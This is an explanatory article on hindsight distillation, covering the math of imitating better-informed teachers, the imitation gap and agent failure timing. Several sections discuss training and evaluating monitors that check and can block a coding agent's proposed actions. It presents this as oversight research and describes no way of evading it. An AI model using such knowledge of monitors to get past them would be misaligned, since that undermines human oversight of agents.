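# Hindsight distillation: training agents with a teacher that has seen the outcome

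## What is hindsight distillation, and what problem does it address?

Hindsight distillation trains an AI model using results that become known only after an action is taken. A model called the *hindsight teacher* reads what followed the action and then judges it. The model being trained, called the *student*, learns to reach the same judgement from the information available before the action. Much of the work concerns *agents*, which are systems built on a language model that pursue a task over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or browsing the web, and read the result of each step before choosing the next.

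A coding agent might have to adapt a program to a new release of a library that has dropped a function the program calls in many places. The agent proposes to replace the function everywhere with its apparent successor. The edit goes ahead, and a narrow test passes. Ten steps later the full test suite fails because some of those places depended on the old behaviour, and the agent spends the rest of the run repairing the wrong files. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in which the agent notices the regression, rolls the edit back and writes a local fix. In our example, a second model receives the record of the whole failed run and is asked whether the edit should have gone ahead. The question is easy because the record includes the failed tests, and the model puts 90% of its probability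 on "stop" and 10% on "allow".

### From verdict to training target

Although the verdict doesn't help that run, it can serve as a training target for a model that will encounter similar edits later.

A *trajectory* is the full record of a run, from the task through every action and observation to the final result. The *prefix* is the part of the trajectory before a given decision. Luo and colleagues write it as hₜ = (q, o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where q is the task, each o is an observation, each a is an action, and oₜ is the last observation before the decision. A *rollout* is one run of the current model on a task to produce training data. *Privileged information* is whatever the teacher receives in training that the student will lack in use. Here it mostly means later events, such as the failed test suite.

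*Distillation* means training one model to match the output probabilities of another. In the library case, the student's input is the task, the prefix and the proposed edit, but not the failed tests, and its target is the teacher's 90/10 split. To come close to the teacher's probabilities on edits it wasn't trained on, the student has to use information that was already available when the edit was proposed, such as the fact that the agent never looked at how the rest of the program used the old function.

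Training needs a number for how far the student is from its target, and the usual choice is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a teacher distribution T and a student distribution S over the same options v,

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(v) · ln( T(v) / S(v) ), summed over all options v.

Suppose the teacher gives 90% to "stop" and 10% to "allow", while the student starts at 30% and 70%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or 0.989 − 0.195 = 0.794. It falls to 0.037 when the student reaches 80% and 20%, and to zero at 90% and 10%. The measure is not symmetric, so swapping teacher and student changes the initial divergence to 1.03. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of work on self-distillation, show that a training step changes the raw score behind each option in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. Here that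 difference is +0.6 for "stop", so its score rises, and −0.6 for "allow", so its score falls. Training on the bare label "stop" would push the student toward 100%, whereas training on the teacher's 90% preserves the teacher's remaining doubt.

### One reward, many steps

Reinforcement learning uses no teacher. The agent attempts the task, an automatic check inspects the final result, and the agent receives a reward of, say, 1 or 0. This reward gives almost no help with *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which steps caused the run to succeed or fail. In the library case, the 0 applies equally to the sensible opening steps, the edit that caused the failure, and the repairs that came after. Robert and Qader point out that a single signal at the end must account for hundreds of tokens, the word fragments that a model emits one at a time. Sampling many runs of the same task helps,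 since steps that recur in the failures and not in the successes gradually stand out. But long runs take a lot of compute, and the comparison requires some successful runs.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) uses a toy puzzle to show how rare success can be. The agent must turn a string of n bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time, and it receives a reward of −1 for each step until the strings match. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible strings, so an agent that explores at random almost never receives any other reward. The standard learning algorithm tested in the paper solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits.

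A language-model agent starts out performing much better than random flipping, so the problem is less severe for it. But the final reward still doesn't provide a separate evaluation of each step, which a hindsight teacher can.

### When runs go wrong, and when it shows

How much such verdicts are worth depends on where in a run the damage happens. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 runs of command-line agents, 1,184 of them failures, on 89 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. The runs came from seven models, each inside three different scaffolds (the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and the output back). Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, after which two people read each failed run in full and settled the labels. They marked three moments:

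| Moment | Definition | Median step | One GPT-5 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | the error that determined the eventual failure | 7 | 2 |
| Lock-in | the point after which the agent did not recover | about 12 | 6 |
| First visible sign | the first output that exposes the error | about 16 | 23 |

In the GPT-5 run, the agent ran a command at step 2 to move into a code repository. The command failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first sign of the problem came at step 23, when the version-control program git reported that the folder was not a repository.

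The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically fell in roughly the first quarter. Within each run, the median window between that error and lock-in was one step, even though the median error and median lock-in points are five steps apart. About 39% of the failures had no window, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

The annotators knew how each run ended when they picked out the decisive error, so the label is itself a hindsight judgement, and "unrecoverable" means only that nobody saw the agent recover. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses a more experimental method, estimating the value of a prefix, which is roughly the agent's chance of still succeeding from that point. Its windows can be far longer: in five runs on bugs in the Python libraries SymPy and Sphinx, the point of no return came 15 to 44 steps after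 the decisive one. The estimates are noisy (a rise from 1 success in 8 to 4 in 8 counts as noise), so the exact steps are not very reliable. In all five runs, though, the decisive step came before the agent had edited anything, so a check on edits alone would have come too late.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether failures could be detected during a run. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 prefixes from 600 runs, half of them failures, and asked whether each run had already passed lock-in. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it missed most of the locked-in cases. It recognised 18.2% of them when given the task's name and the agent's behaviour, and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. It flagged only 3.7–8.7% of failures before lock-in. Sonnet is a general-purpose model and was only prompted for this task, so a monitor trained for it might do much better.

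In 57.9% of the failures, the information needed to avoid the decisive error was already available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. The study calls these errors epistemic. This suggests that a student that sees only the prefix would often have useful information. Of the successful runs, 71% also contained at least one error, which the agent then repaired. This complicates both training methods. A final reward of 1 reinforces those errors along with everything else, while a teacher that flagged every error would interrupt many runs that were going to succeed. The seven models date from 2025, and the step counts may not apply to newer ones.

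### Training a monitor, training the agent

Hindsight distillation can produce a *monitor*, a model that checks each action an agent proposes before the computer carries it out. The monitor takes the task, the prefix and the proposed action, and outputs a verdict such as "allow" or "stop". A different team, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), trained such a monitor, HiSentinel, for coding agents in *Learning When and How to Intervene*.

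The other use is to train the agent itself. Here the student receives only the task and the prefix, and generates the next action token by token. The teacher scores the same tokens, but its context also includes an error message, a reference solution or the final result. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model as the student, given this extra information, and the student generates the rollouts.

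Bad training affects a monitor and an agent differently. A badly trained monitor blocks sound actions or lets harmful ones through, but the agent keeps its skills and an operator can switch the monitor off. Training the agent itself on bad lessons, however, gives it bad habits.

### Relabelling the goal instead of judging the action

Both uses re-evaluate an action while keeping the task the same, whereas an older technique keeps the actions and changes the task. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the learning algorithm stores the attempt a second time, with the goal moved to where the puck went. With this change, the same algorithm could solve the bit-flipping puzzle with up to 50 bits, compared with 13 before.

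*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents as Hindsight Supervised Learning. A large model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads each finished run and lists every goal the agent actually achieved. If an agent told to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet put a mug in the fridge instead, its run becomes a correct demonstration of that second task. The method then fine-tunes a small agent, Llama-3.2-1B, on these runs together with ordinary demonstrations. It leaves steps irrelevant to the new goal out of the loss and favours runs that reach harder goals directly.

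On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the agent's success rate in unfamiliar rooms rose from 78.4% to 97.8%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where a run can achieve only one goal, the gain was much smaller, from 63.8 to 67.0 on a 100-point score. Li and colleagues checked 200 relabelled runs by hand and found that 180 were labelled correctly. In one of the mislabelled runs, the relabelling model had credited the agent with putting a cool tomato in the fridge when the agent had only cooled it. *AgentHER* (2026), a similar method for failed runs, tries to screen out such mistakes by accepting a new goal only if the observations support it and two separate model judges are confident that the run achieved it.

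The main difference between relabelling and hindsight distillation is how they use knowledge of the outcome. Relabelling puts it in the student's input as the new goal, so the student can see what makes the actions right. Hindsight distillation uses it to shape the training target but keeps it out of the input. Relabelling also teaches the student little about mistakes. For example, Hindsight Supervised Learning discards a run that achieved no meaningful goal, so the student learns nothing from the edit that ruined it.

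Both approaches assume that judging a finished run is easier than acting well in an unfinished one. Li and colleagues have some evidence for this. The model that relabelled runs with 90% accuracy completed only 20.9% of the chores in unfamiliar rooms when it acted as the agent. The gap is wide, though the two percentages measure different things.

### Earlier work on better-informed teachers

The statistical idea is older than today's language models. *A new learning paradigm* (Vapnik and Vashist, 2009) introduced it as learning using privileged information. Ordinary training data come in pairs (x, y), a description and the right answer. Learning using privileged information adds a third element, x*, which is available for past cases but not for new ones. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of surgery, where x is what doctors know before the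 operation, y is the outcome three weeks after it, and x* is the record of complications and symptoms in between. In another example, x* consists of exchange rates from after the moment of prediction, which the paper calls "future-in-the-past" information. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on the 2009 paper, had already listed time-series prediction with future events as an example.

A teacher could help by reducing the number of examples a learner needs. When no rule of the chosen kind sorts the training data perfectly, a support vector machine (a standard classifier of the period) has to estimate both the rule and how badly it misses each example. If a teacher supplied those amounts, the learner would only have to estimate the rule. The bound on the excess error would then shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so about 320 examples could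 be as useful as 100,000. Real teachers do not know these amounts, so the method approximates them from x*, and it helps only to the extent that x* makes them easy to approximate.

Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, combined this with distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had proposed as a way to copy a large model into a smaller one. They first train a teacher on x* alone, for instance on a specialist's written reports about biopsy images. They then record the teacher's probabilities for each case, smoothed by a temperature setting. Finally, they train a student on the images, with a loss that weights the true answer by 1 − λ and agreement with the teacher by λ. Setting λ between 0 and 1 lets the student learn from the teacher while still relying on the true answers where the teacher is no help.

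Hindsight distillation usually changes only the teacher's input in this recipe. Lopez-Paz and colleagues' teacher received only the privileged description, while the teacher in hindsight distillation receives everything the student does, plus the later events. Self-distillation also uses the same model as teacher and student, so the teacher's only advantage is the extra information it receives. Robert and Qader report more than two hundred works on self-distillation by August 2026, with tool-using agents among its two largest branches.

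## What can a student learn from a teacher that knows more than it does?

A simple betting game isolates the effect of this extra information. A fair coin lies under a cup. Bet A pays 1 if the coin shows heads, bet B pays 1 if it shows tails, and a safe option pays 0.8 either way. Only the teacher can see the coin. It gives the student a *best-action label*, which is the action that pays most given the result, so the label is always A after heads and B after tails.

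The student sees the same cup every round, so it must use the same probabilities in both cases. If it learns to match the teacher, it bets on A half the time and on B half the time, and earns 0.5 per round on average. It would earn 0.8 by always playing safe, but the teacher never recommends that, because it can see the coin and always has a better bet.

### The student learns an average

The same thing happens whenever a student imitates a better-informed teacher. Let h be the student's context and u the privileged information. T_u(v) is the teacher's probability for option v when it sees both, and S(v) is the student's probability when it sees only h. Finally, let T̄(v) be the average of T_u(v) over every u consistent with h, weighted by how likely each one is. The expected training loss then splits in two:

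E[KL(T_u ‖ S)] = E[KL(T_u ‖ T̄)] + E[KL(T̄ ‖ S)].

The proof inserts T̄ into the logarithm inside the KL divergence:

ln( T_u(v) / S(v) ) = ln( T_u(v) / T̄(v) ) + ln( T̄(v) / S(v) ).

We weight both sides by T_u(v), sum over the options and average over u. The first piece then becomes the first term above. The logarithm in the second piece doesn't depend on u, so averaging replaces T_u with T̄ and gives the second term.

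The first term doesn't contain S, so training can't reduce it. It equals the *conditional mutual information* between the teacher's choice and the privileged information u, which measures how much that choice still depends on u once h is known. The second term is the student's distance from the averaged teacher, and it reaches zero when S = T̄. The student that minimizes this loss therefore outputs the average of the teacher's answers over all the results consistent with the student's context.

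In the coin game, T̄ gives 50% to each bet and nothing to the safe option. Whichever way the coin lands, the teacher's divergence from this average is ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.693, so a perfectly trained student still has this loss. A student that plays safe 80% of the time and makes each bet 10% of the time has a higher loss of ln 10, or about 2.303, yet it earns 0.74 per round, while the perfectly trained student earns 0.5. A student that always plays safe has an infinite loss and earns the most of the three.

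Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the averaging result for agents that imitate an expert, in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. Three papers from 2026 prove it for on-policy self-distillation: *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues), *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni). Feng and colleagues show that the student's size affects how closely it can approach the average but doesn't change the target. Hossain and colleagues add that the averaged teacher is at least as uncertain as the individual teachers are on average, so imitation can make a student less decisive.

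The leftover term seems to appear in practice. When Yang and colleagues trained a model against a copy of itself that had a reference solution, the divergence between the two dropped for a few steps and then stayed close to its starting value. With a separate teacher that saw only what the student saw, the divergence kept falling. They also link the leftover term to leakage, in which a trained student refers to information that only its teacher had. But a large gap between teacher and student can have causes other than the teacher's extra knowledge. In one small model, Hossain and colleagues traced 55% of the gap to a difference in the prompt template and only 30% to the content of the reference solution.

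The kind of average the student learns depends on the direction of the divergence. If student and teacher are swapped, the best student is the geometric mean of the teacher's distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. Robert and Qader say this reversed form pushes a student to settle on a single mode of the teacher instead of covering them all. Reversing the divergence barely helps in the coin game. If the teacher gives 98% to the winning bet and 1% to each other option, the student plays safe 1% of the time under the ordinary loss and only about 5% under the reversed one.

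The problem in the coin game comes from the question the teacher answers, since averaging isn't harmful in itself. Suppose a monitor checks edits like the one in the library case, and 3 in 10 edits that look alike to it end in a failed test suite. If the teacher gives "stop" a probability of 90% after a failure and 10% after a success, the student learns to give it 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%, which is a reasonable warning level for an edit with a 30% chance of failing.

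### Best-action labels and outcome scores

A trainer could instead ask the teacher for an *outcome score*, a rating of how well a given action turned out. In the coin game the scores are simply the payoffs:

| Option | Score on heads | Score on tails | Average score | Share of best-action labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Bet B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Play safe | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0% |

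A student that learns to predict these scores with the smallest squared error also learns the average for each option, here 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. If it picks the option with the highest prediction, it plays safe. Some error remains because no student can predict whether bet A will pay 1 or 0, but that error doesn't change the ranking.

Both students average over the same coin tosses, but one averages labels and learns how often each action turns out best, while the other averages scores and learns how much each action is worth. Labels leave out how much better one action is than another. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sailor who must choose between two routes before knowing the wind. In an east wind, which has a 49% chance, route 1 takes 100 units of time and route 2 takes 1. In a west wind, which has a 51% chance,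 the times are 50 and 51. A student that followed the more common label would choose route 1, which is best in hindsight 51% of the time, but only by a single unit. Its average time is 74.5, nearly three times route 2's average of 26.5.

The failure can occur without a safe option or a large asymmetry in time. In *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) construct a one-step problem with two hidden states and two actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the first state, action 2 gives a smaller reward ε in the second, and a mismatch gives nothing. One of the signals the student can receive leaves both states equally likely. The informed teacher matches its action to the state, so after that signal a student that imitates it chooses each action half the time, for an expected reward of (1 + ε)/4. Always choosing action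 1 would give 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the expected rewards are 0.275 for imitation and 0.5 for always choosing action 1. The proof covers the whole family of commonly used divergences, so switching from one to another doesn't fix this case.

However, scores are harder to obtain than labels, first because somebody has to rate actions that nobody tried. In the coin game, the rules determine what bet B would have paid in a round where the player chose bet A. But the record of the failed library migration contains only the edit the agent made. A teacher rating the alternative of first reading how the program uses the old function has to guess what would have happened next, unless someone reruns the task from that point.

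A second difficulty is that hidden information may have influenced the actions in the log. Suppose the log comes from players who had peeked under the cup. They bet on A only after heads and on B only after tails, so every bet in the log paid 1. A student that averages the logged scores rates both bets at 1, prefers them to the safe option, and earns 0.5. More such data doesn't help. An agent's logs could have the same defect if they include runs by engineers who already knew the codebase, since a risky shortcut looks safe when the only people who take it already know it is safe. Sinclair and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the log contains all the relevant outside events, and they note that partly observed events may call for causal methods.

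A scorer must also take the student's own context into account. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with a score that depends only on the hidden state. In their example, a student takes action 1 after the ambiguous signal and action 2 after the clear one. In the second state it sometimes receives the clear signal and earns ε, so the score for that state is above zero. When it receives the ambiguous signal in that state, it takes action 1 and earns nothing, but the score still credits it with reward it can earn only after the clear signal. A hindsight teacher should therefore read the prefix as well as the later events.

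### Why the student never learns to look

So far the student has had no way to find out how the coin landed. Suppose it now has a fourth option, which is to look under the cup for a penalty of 0.05 and then make the winning bet. This earns 0.95 whichever way the coin landed and is the best thing the student can do. But the teacher has already seen how the coin landed, so looking would only reduce its reward by 0.05. Its labels are still A and B, so a student that imitates it still earns 0.5 and never learns to look.

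Outcome scores can fix this, because looking scores 0.95 on average and the safe option only 0.8. But the result depends on how the scores account for later moves. Suppose the student first decides whether to look, then chooses a bet or the safe option. If the first move is scored as though someone who knows the coin will play the second perfectly, not looking scores 1 and looking scores 0.95. The student therefore doesn't look, and without knowing the coin, it takes the safe option and scores 0.8. If the first move is instead scored as though the student will make the second using only what it knows by then, not looking scores 0.8 and the student looks.

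A coding agent can lose useful habits in this way, such as reading the callers of a function, running the tests or printing a variable. These actions take up steps without changing the program. The final test results can show a teacher which calls would break, so it can give a high probability to the correct edit without taking these steps first. A student that imitates it may learn to edit without checking.

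Weihs and colleagues call the resulting difference between teacher and student the *imitation gap*, and show how it can accumulate over many steps. In their 1D-Lighthouse problem, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor that runs from −N to N, with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student sees only a short distance, so its best strategy is to walk in one direction until it can see the end of the corridor, and turn round if the goal isn't there. But when neither end is in sight, the teacher goes left half the time and right half the time, so a student that imitates it chooses at random at every step until it can see an end.

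For N = 4 and a view of one square, the sensible strategy takes 7 steps on average and the imitator takes 13. For N = 100, they take 199 and 9,901, because the time a random walk needs grows with the square of the distance. Weihs and colleagues also trained students on a two-dimensional version with teachers that could see different distances. The students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own, even though teachers with a wider view are better at the task.

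An imitation gap can also harm later training. In another of their examples, Poisoned Doors, one door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code that the agent has to find by trial and error. The other doors need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. With four doors, its imitator opens one of the three doors without a code at random, for an average reward of −2/3. Reinforcement learning could in principle correct this afterwards, but it would start from a student that has learned never to try the code, so it would be better to skip imitation altogether.

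### A perfect teacher that transfers nothing

In these examples the student learns something harmful. Feng and colleagues construct a case in which the teacher always succeeds and the student learns nothing.

The task is to write a string of T bits, and a checker accepts the string only if all the bits are equal. The untrained student writes random bits, so it succeeds with probability 2/2ᵀ, or 1 in 512 for ten bits. After the student finishes, the teacher reads the whole string and recommends its last bit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string itself, with that bit in its context, it would always succeed.

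At the fourth position, for example, the student has seen three of its own random bits. The last bit, which determines the teacher's advice, is independent of them and equally likely to be 0 or 1. The averaged teacher therefore gives 50% to each, as the student already does, and the same holds at every other position. The teacher differs from the student by ln 2 at every step, but this difference is irreducible, so training doesn't change the student.

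The student could succeed at this task every time by repeating its first bit, but the teacher coordinates its bits using knowledge of the outcome, which the student doesn't have. Neither a teacher's success rate nor how much it disagrees with the student shows whether the student can learn anything from it.

Feng and colleagues also give a condition under which a teacher does help. Let Q(h, v) be the current student's chance of success if it chooses option v in context h and then continues in its usual way. To a first approximation, a change in the student's probabilities is useful if it moves probability toward options with higher Q. Feng and colleagues prove that averaging the teacher over the privileged information preserves the average change in Q, so if the teacher's changes raise Q on average, the averaged teacher's changes do too. In the coin game, where Q is the average payoff instead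 of the chance of success, a student that currently plays safe has Q = 0.8 for that option and 0.5 for each bet. Following the teacher's labels would lower the student's average payoff from 0.8 to 0.5, so the labels fail this test even though the teacher wins every round.

Hossain and colleagues measured something close to how often real teachers rely on information the student can't get. They cut off a student's solutions to competition mathematics problems partway through and had the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, continue from there, either on its own or with a reference solution in its context. When the original attempt had failed, the model reached the right answer in 77% of continuations with the reference solution and 37% without it. A reference solution to a different problem gave no benefit, so the difference came from the content. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were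 99% and 95%.

The teacher can therefore help most on failed runs, but much of that help may depend on the answer in its context. In standard training, about 72% of the student's attempts did not reach a correct answer, so most of the supervision applied to such runs. But the experiment doesn't separate the part of the loss that depends on seeing the answer from the part that doesn't. Some of the 40-point advantage could come from corrections that the student could have worked out from the problem, which are the ones training should pass on.

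### When copying works

Copying a better-informed teacher works if the student can reconstruct the teacher's extra information from its own context. The conditional mutual information is then zero. The teacher's answer doesn't vary with anything the context leaves open, so averaging over those possibilities gives the same answer.

Cai and colleagues turn this into a formal requirement, which they call the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must determine the first hidden state, and the previous hidden state, the last action and the new observation must together determine each later one. An agent can then track the hidden state exactly without seeing it. Training separately learns how an expert that knows the state should act and a decoder that recovers the state from the student's observations. If at most a fraction ε of runs contain a decoding error, the student loses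 at most Hε in total reward compared with the expert, where H is the number of steps and the reward per step is at most 1. The number of training runs and the computing time grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The condition is strict, but many physical tasks come close to meeting it. Cai and colleagues credit this kind of teaching with several successes in driving and robot locomotion. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), a system for simulated driving, the teacher received the exact layout of the road and the positions of other road users, while the student had only camera images. Most of this information was visible in the images, so the student's task was mainly perception. In *RMA* (2021), a controller for four-legged robots, the teacher received physical properties such as the friction of the ground. The student couldn't measure friction directly, but it could estimate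 it from how the robot had responded to recent commands.

Software agents fall in between. More than half of the failures that Zhao and colleagues studied were what they call epistemic errors, and a student could in principle learn a teacher's corrections of these. But when the deciding fact is in a file that the agent hasn't opened, the agent should learn to open that file.

Conditions also look favourable when the agent's actions don't affect the events that the teacher has seen. Sinclair and colleagues study how to place virtual machines on a cloud provider's servers. Customers' future requests determine whether a placement was good, but the placement doesn't change the requests. An engineer can therefore rate untried actions by replaying a recorded day of requests with different decisions and calculating exactly what each would have led to.

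Copying the best action in hindsight can be unsafe even when the agent's actions don't affect what happens next. A bet doesn't change how a coin lands, for example, but a student that can't see the result in advance can't reliably copy a teacher that can. The method therefore trains the student on scores for each possible action. It picks a recorded sequence of requests and runs the current student on it. For each situation the student reaches, a *hindsight planner*, an optimisation program that sees the rest of the sequence, scores each action by how well it could turn out. Once trained, the student needs neither the planner nor knowledge of future requests.

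Even these scores are too optimistic, because the planner computes them as if every later decision will also be made with knowledge of the future. Sinclair and colleagues define *hindsight bias* as the overestimate for the highest-scoring action minus the overestimate for the best action. They prove that a student following the scores loses at most the total bias along the way. The two-move coin game fits their setting if the player, instead of looking, pays 0.05 to postpone the bet until everyone can see the coin. The planner scores betting now at 1, but the player can get only 0.8, so the overestimate is 0.2. Its score for postponing, 0.95, is correct. The bias is therefore 0.2, and the actual loss is 0.15. If the planner overestimated every action by the same amount, it would rank them correctly and the bias would be zero.

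The bias is small in many allocation problems, but the paper proves that in some problems the loss grows in proportion to the number of steps. In a hiring problem where five candidates arrive one at a time, the student earned 2.17 after training on a single recorded sequence, compared with 2.22 for the best possible policy and 1.67 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Scheduling airline bookings over 100 requests was harder. The student fell 13% short of the best policy, and reinforcement learning fell 16.5% short.

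Nobody could calculate the bias in advance for the cloud servers. In simulations with real request data from five server clusters, the student used on average between 0.02 and 3.2 fewer active machines than the provider's existing rule, and the savings were statistically significant in three clusters. Reinforcement learning did worse than the existing rule in four of the five. These are good results for a setting where the simulator is nearly exact and an agent's decisions don't affect later requests, whereas a coding agent's edits determine which tests fail.

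Stock trading lies between the two. *Universal Trading for Order Execution with Oracle Policy Distillation* (Fang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) trains a student to sell a given number of shares over a day at good prices. The teacher learns when to sell by seeing the day's future prices, while the student sees only past ones. A large sale pushes the price down, which would make the recorded future prices inaccurate. The method assumes that the price recovers by the next time step, and it penalizes the temporary drop in the reward.

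The student's loss combines reinforcement learning on its own results with a term for matching the teacher's actions. On 33,176 orders for Chinese shares from May and June 2019, the student sold at prices 6.17 basis points above the day's average, where a basis point is 0.01%. This was about a fifth more than the 5.19 that the same student achieved without a teacher. The gain suggests that past prices contained some hints of what the teacher saw. In one example, the student missed good opportunities at the start of the day, when it had no prices to use.

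### Ways to close the gap

The trading system reduces the problem by keeping the reward in the loss, but with a fixed weight on imitation, the student still follows some of the teacher's bad advice. Suppose the student in the three-option coin game maximises its average payoff minus μ times its imitation loss, and bets with probability p, split equally between the two bets. Its payoff is 0.8 − 0.3p and its imitation loss is −ln(p/2), so the best value is p = μ/0.3, up to a maximum of 1. At μ = 0.03 it still bets in one round out of ten, and from μ = 0.3 upward it always bets, as it would without the reward. A smaller μ would reduce the damage, but it would also weaken the teacher's influence in situations where copying is harmless.

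ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, therefore adjusts the mixture in every situation:

loss = w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reinforcement-learning loss).

To choose w, the method trains an auxiliary policy only to imitate the teacher, using the same information the student has. w is close to 1 when the auxiliary policy confidently reproduces the teacher's action, because the student can then safely copy it, and falls toward 0 when the two differ widely, so that the student learns mainly from the reward. In the coin game, the auxiliary policy ends up giving each bet a probability of 50%, so its distance from the teacher is ln 2. If the weight were e^(−5d) for a distance d, for example, w would be about 0.03.

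Across thirteen tasks, including grid worlds and navigation in realistic indoor scenes, ADVISOR did better than pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and fixed combinations of the two. But it relies on the reward where the teacher stops being useful, so a long task with a single reward at the end is still difficult. The auxiliary policy may also disagree with the teacher only because it hasn't finished learning, in which case the student loses advice it could have used.

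A cruder filter works for language models. Hossain and colleagues sample eight attempts at each problem, check the final answers, and apply the teacher only along the shortest correct attempt. They usually give the teacher one of the student's failed attempts at the same problem instead of a reference solution. Compared with standard self-distillation, the method raised average scores on three mathematics competitions by 0.6 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1.9 points at 4 billion and 3.1 points at 8 billion. Generating the attempts takes more compute.

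On these successful runs, the teacher's probabilities hardly changed when the researchers replaced its reference solution with something else or left it empty. The improvement probably came more from the choice of runs than from the teacher's extra information. The filter avoids the imitation gap by keeping runs where the gap is small, so it also gives up most of the corrections that hindsight could provide for failures.

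Another approach is to adapt the teacher to the student. Feng and colleagues reward their teacher for turning failed attempts into correct ones, but penalise it for departing from what the student would have written. In tests on the 1.7-billion-parameter model, standard self-distillation scored 42.8% on average. Showing the teacher the student's complete attempt raised the score to just 43.4%, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt raised it to 42.9%. Doing both raised it to 48.4%. The extra hindsight helped the student little until the teacher learned to express it in a form the student could use. A single run with a larger model gained only 0.8 points, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

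All of these methods need some signal of success. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, deal with the case in which the student has only the expert's demonstrations and a simulator without rewards. Their main example is a choice between two doors. Behind one is gold worth 10 and behind the other a tiger that costs 100, and the agent can listen at the doors for a cost of 1. The expert knows where the tiger is and never listens. An imitator opens a door at random and loses 45 on average, while an agent that listens first, assuming that it always hears correctly, gains 9. (The paper's own figures also include a discount for later rewards.)

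The method infers what the expert wants instead of copying what it does. It uses the demonstrations to estimate a range of plausible reward functions, all of which assign a high reward to the gold and a low one to the tiger. It then calculates the best policy for an agent that doesn't know where the tiger is, and this policy can include listening. But the demonstrations contain no evidence about the penalty for listening, since no expert ever listened. A designer has to supply an estimate of the penalty as a prior, and if the estimate is much too high, the agent won't listen.

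The estimate doesn't have to be precise. In the coin game, looking under the cup is worthwhile for any penalty below 0.2, which is four times the actual penalty. For a coding agent, a designer would need a rough penalty for running a test or opening a file, and can often estimate it from the time and compute the action takes.

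## How is a monitor trained to judge an action before it is carried out?

A monitor only has to decide whether a proposed action should go ahead, which is easier than finding the best action, as an agent must. A student that averages its teacher's answers to that question learns a usable warning level. HiSentinel, a monitor for coding agents, learns this way. Zhao and colleagues, who developed it, are a different team from the one that studied the Terminal-Bench failures.

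HiSentinel gives one of three verdicts on each proposed action:

| Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Allow | The computer carries out the action unchanged. |
| Redirect | The monitor withholds the action and sends the agent a short correction. The agent then proposes a new action. |
| Pause | The run stops until a human answers a question from the monitor. |

In the library case, a redirect might be an instruction to look at the code that calls the old function before replacing it. A pause would make sense if the project's owner were the only person who could say whether the old behaviour must be kept.

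Zhao and colleagues want the monitor to intervene only if that makes the agent more likely to complete the task. Many errors don't justify intervening, because agents often correct their own mistakes, as they did in most of the successful Terminal-Bench runs.

### Labels written after the fact

The training data, called SWE-Intervene, consist of 6,923 decision points, each just before a coding agent carried out an action. About half come from Open-SWE-Traces and a sixth from SWE-Hero, both collections of recorded agent runs. The remaining third come from SWE-chat, which records developers working with coding agents. Zhao and colleagues favoured points where an error began to spread or the agent overlooked decisive evidence, and added others where the agent was making reasonable progress or already fixing a mistake. A score on these data therefore measures performance on selected decisions,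 not on the routine steps that make up most of a run.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the labels. It read the task, the history, the proposed action and the recorded continuation, and had to answer three questions about every possible intervention. Does the problem seriously threaten the task, or is the action merely untidy? Has the agent already identified the problem and begun to recover? What loss would an intervention prevent, or what obstacle would it remove? The library edit would get the label "redirect" because it breaks the test suite, the agent hasn't identified the problem, and stopping the edit would prevent the agent's later repairs to the wrong files.

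Human reviewers, who could also see the continuation, then checked the interventions that GPT-5.5 had proposed. They rejected 570 of 2,252, or 25.3%. In most of these cases the agent could recover from the action, was already dealing with the problem, or didn't need a human yet. The audit concentrated on proposed interventions, so it did less to catch harmful actions that GPT-5.5 had wrongly allowed.

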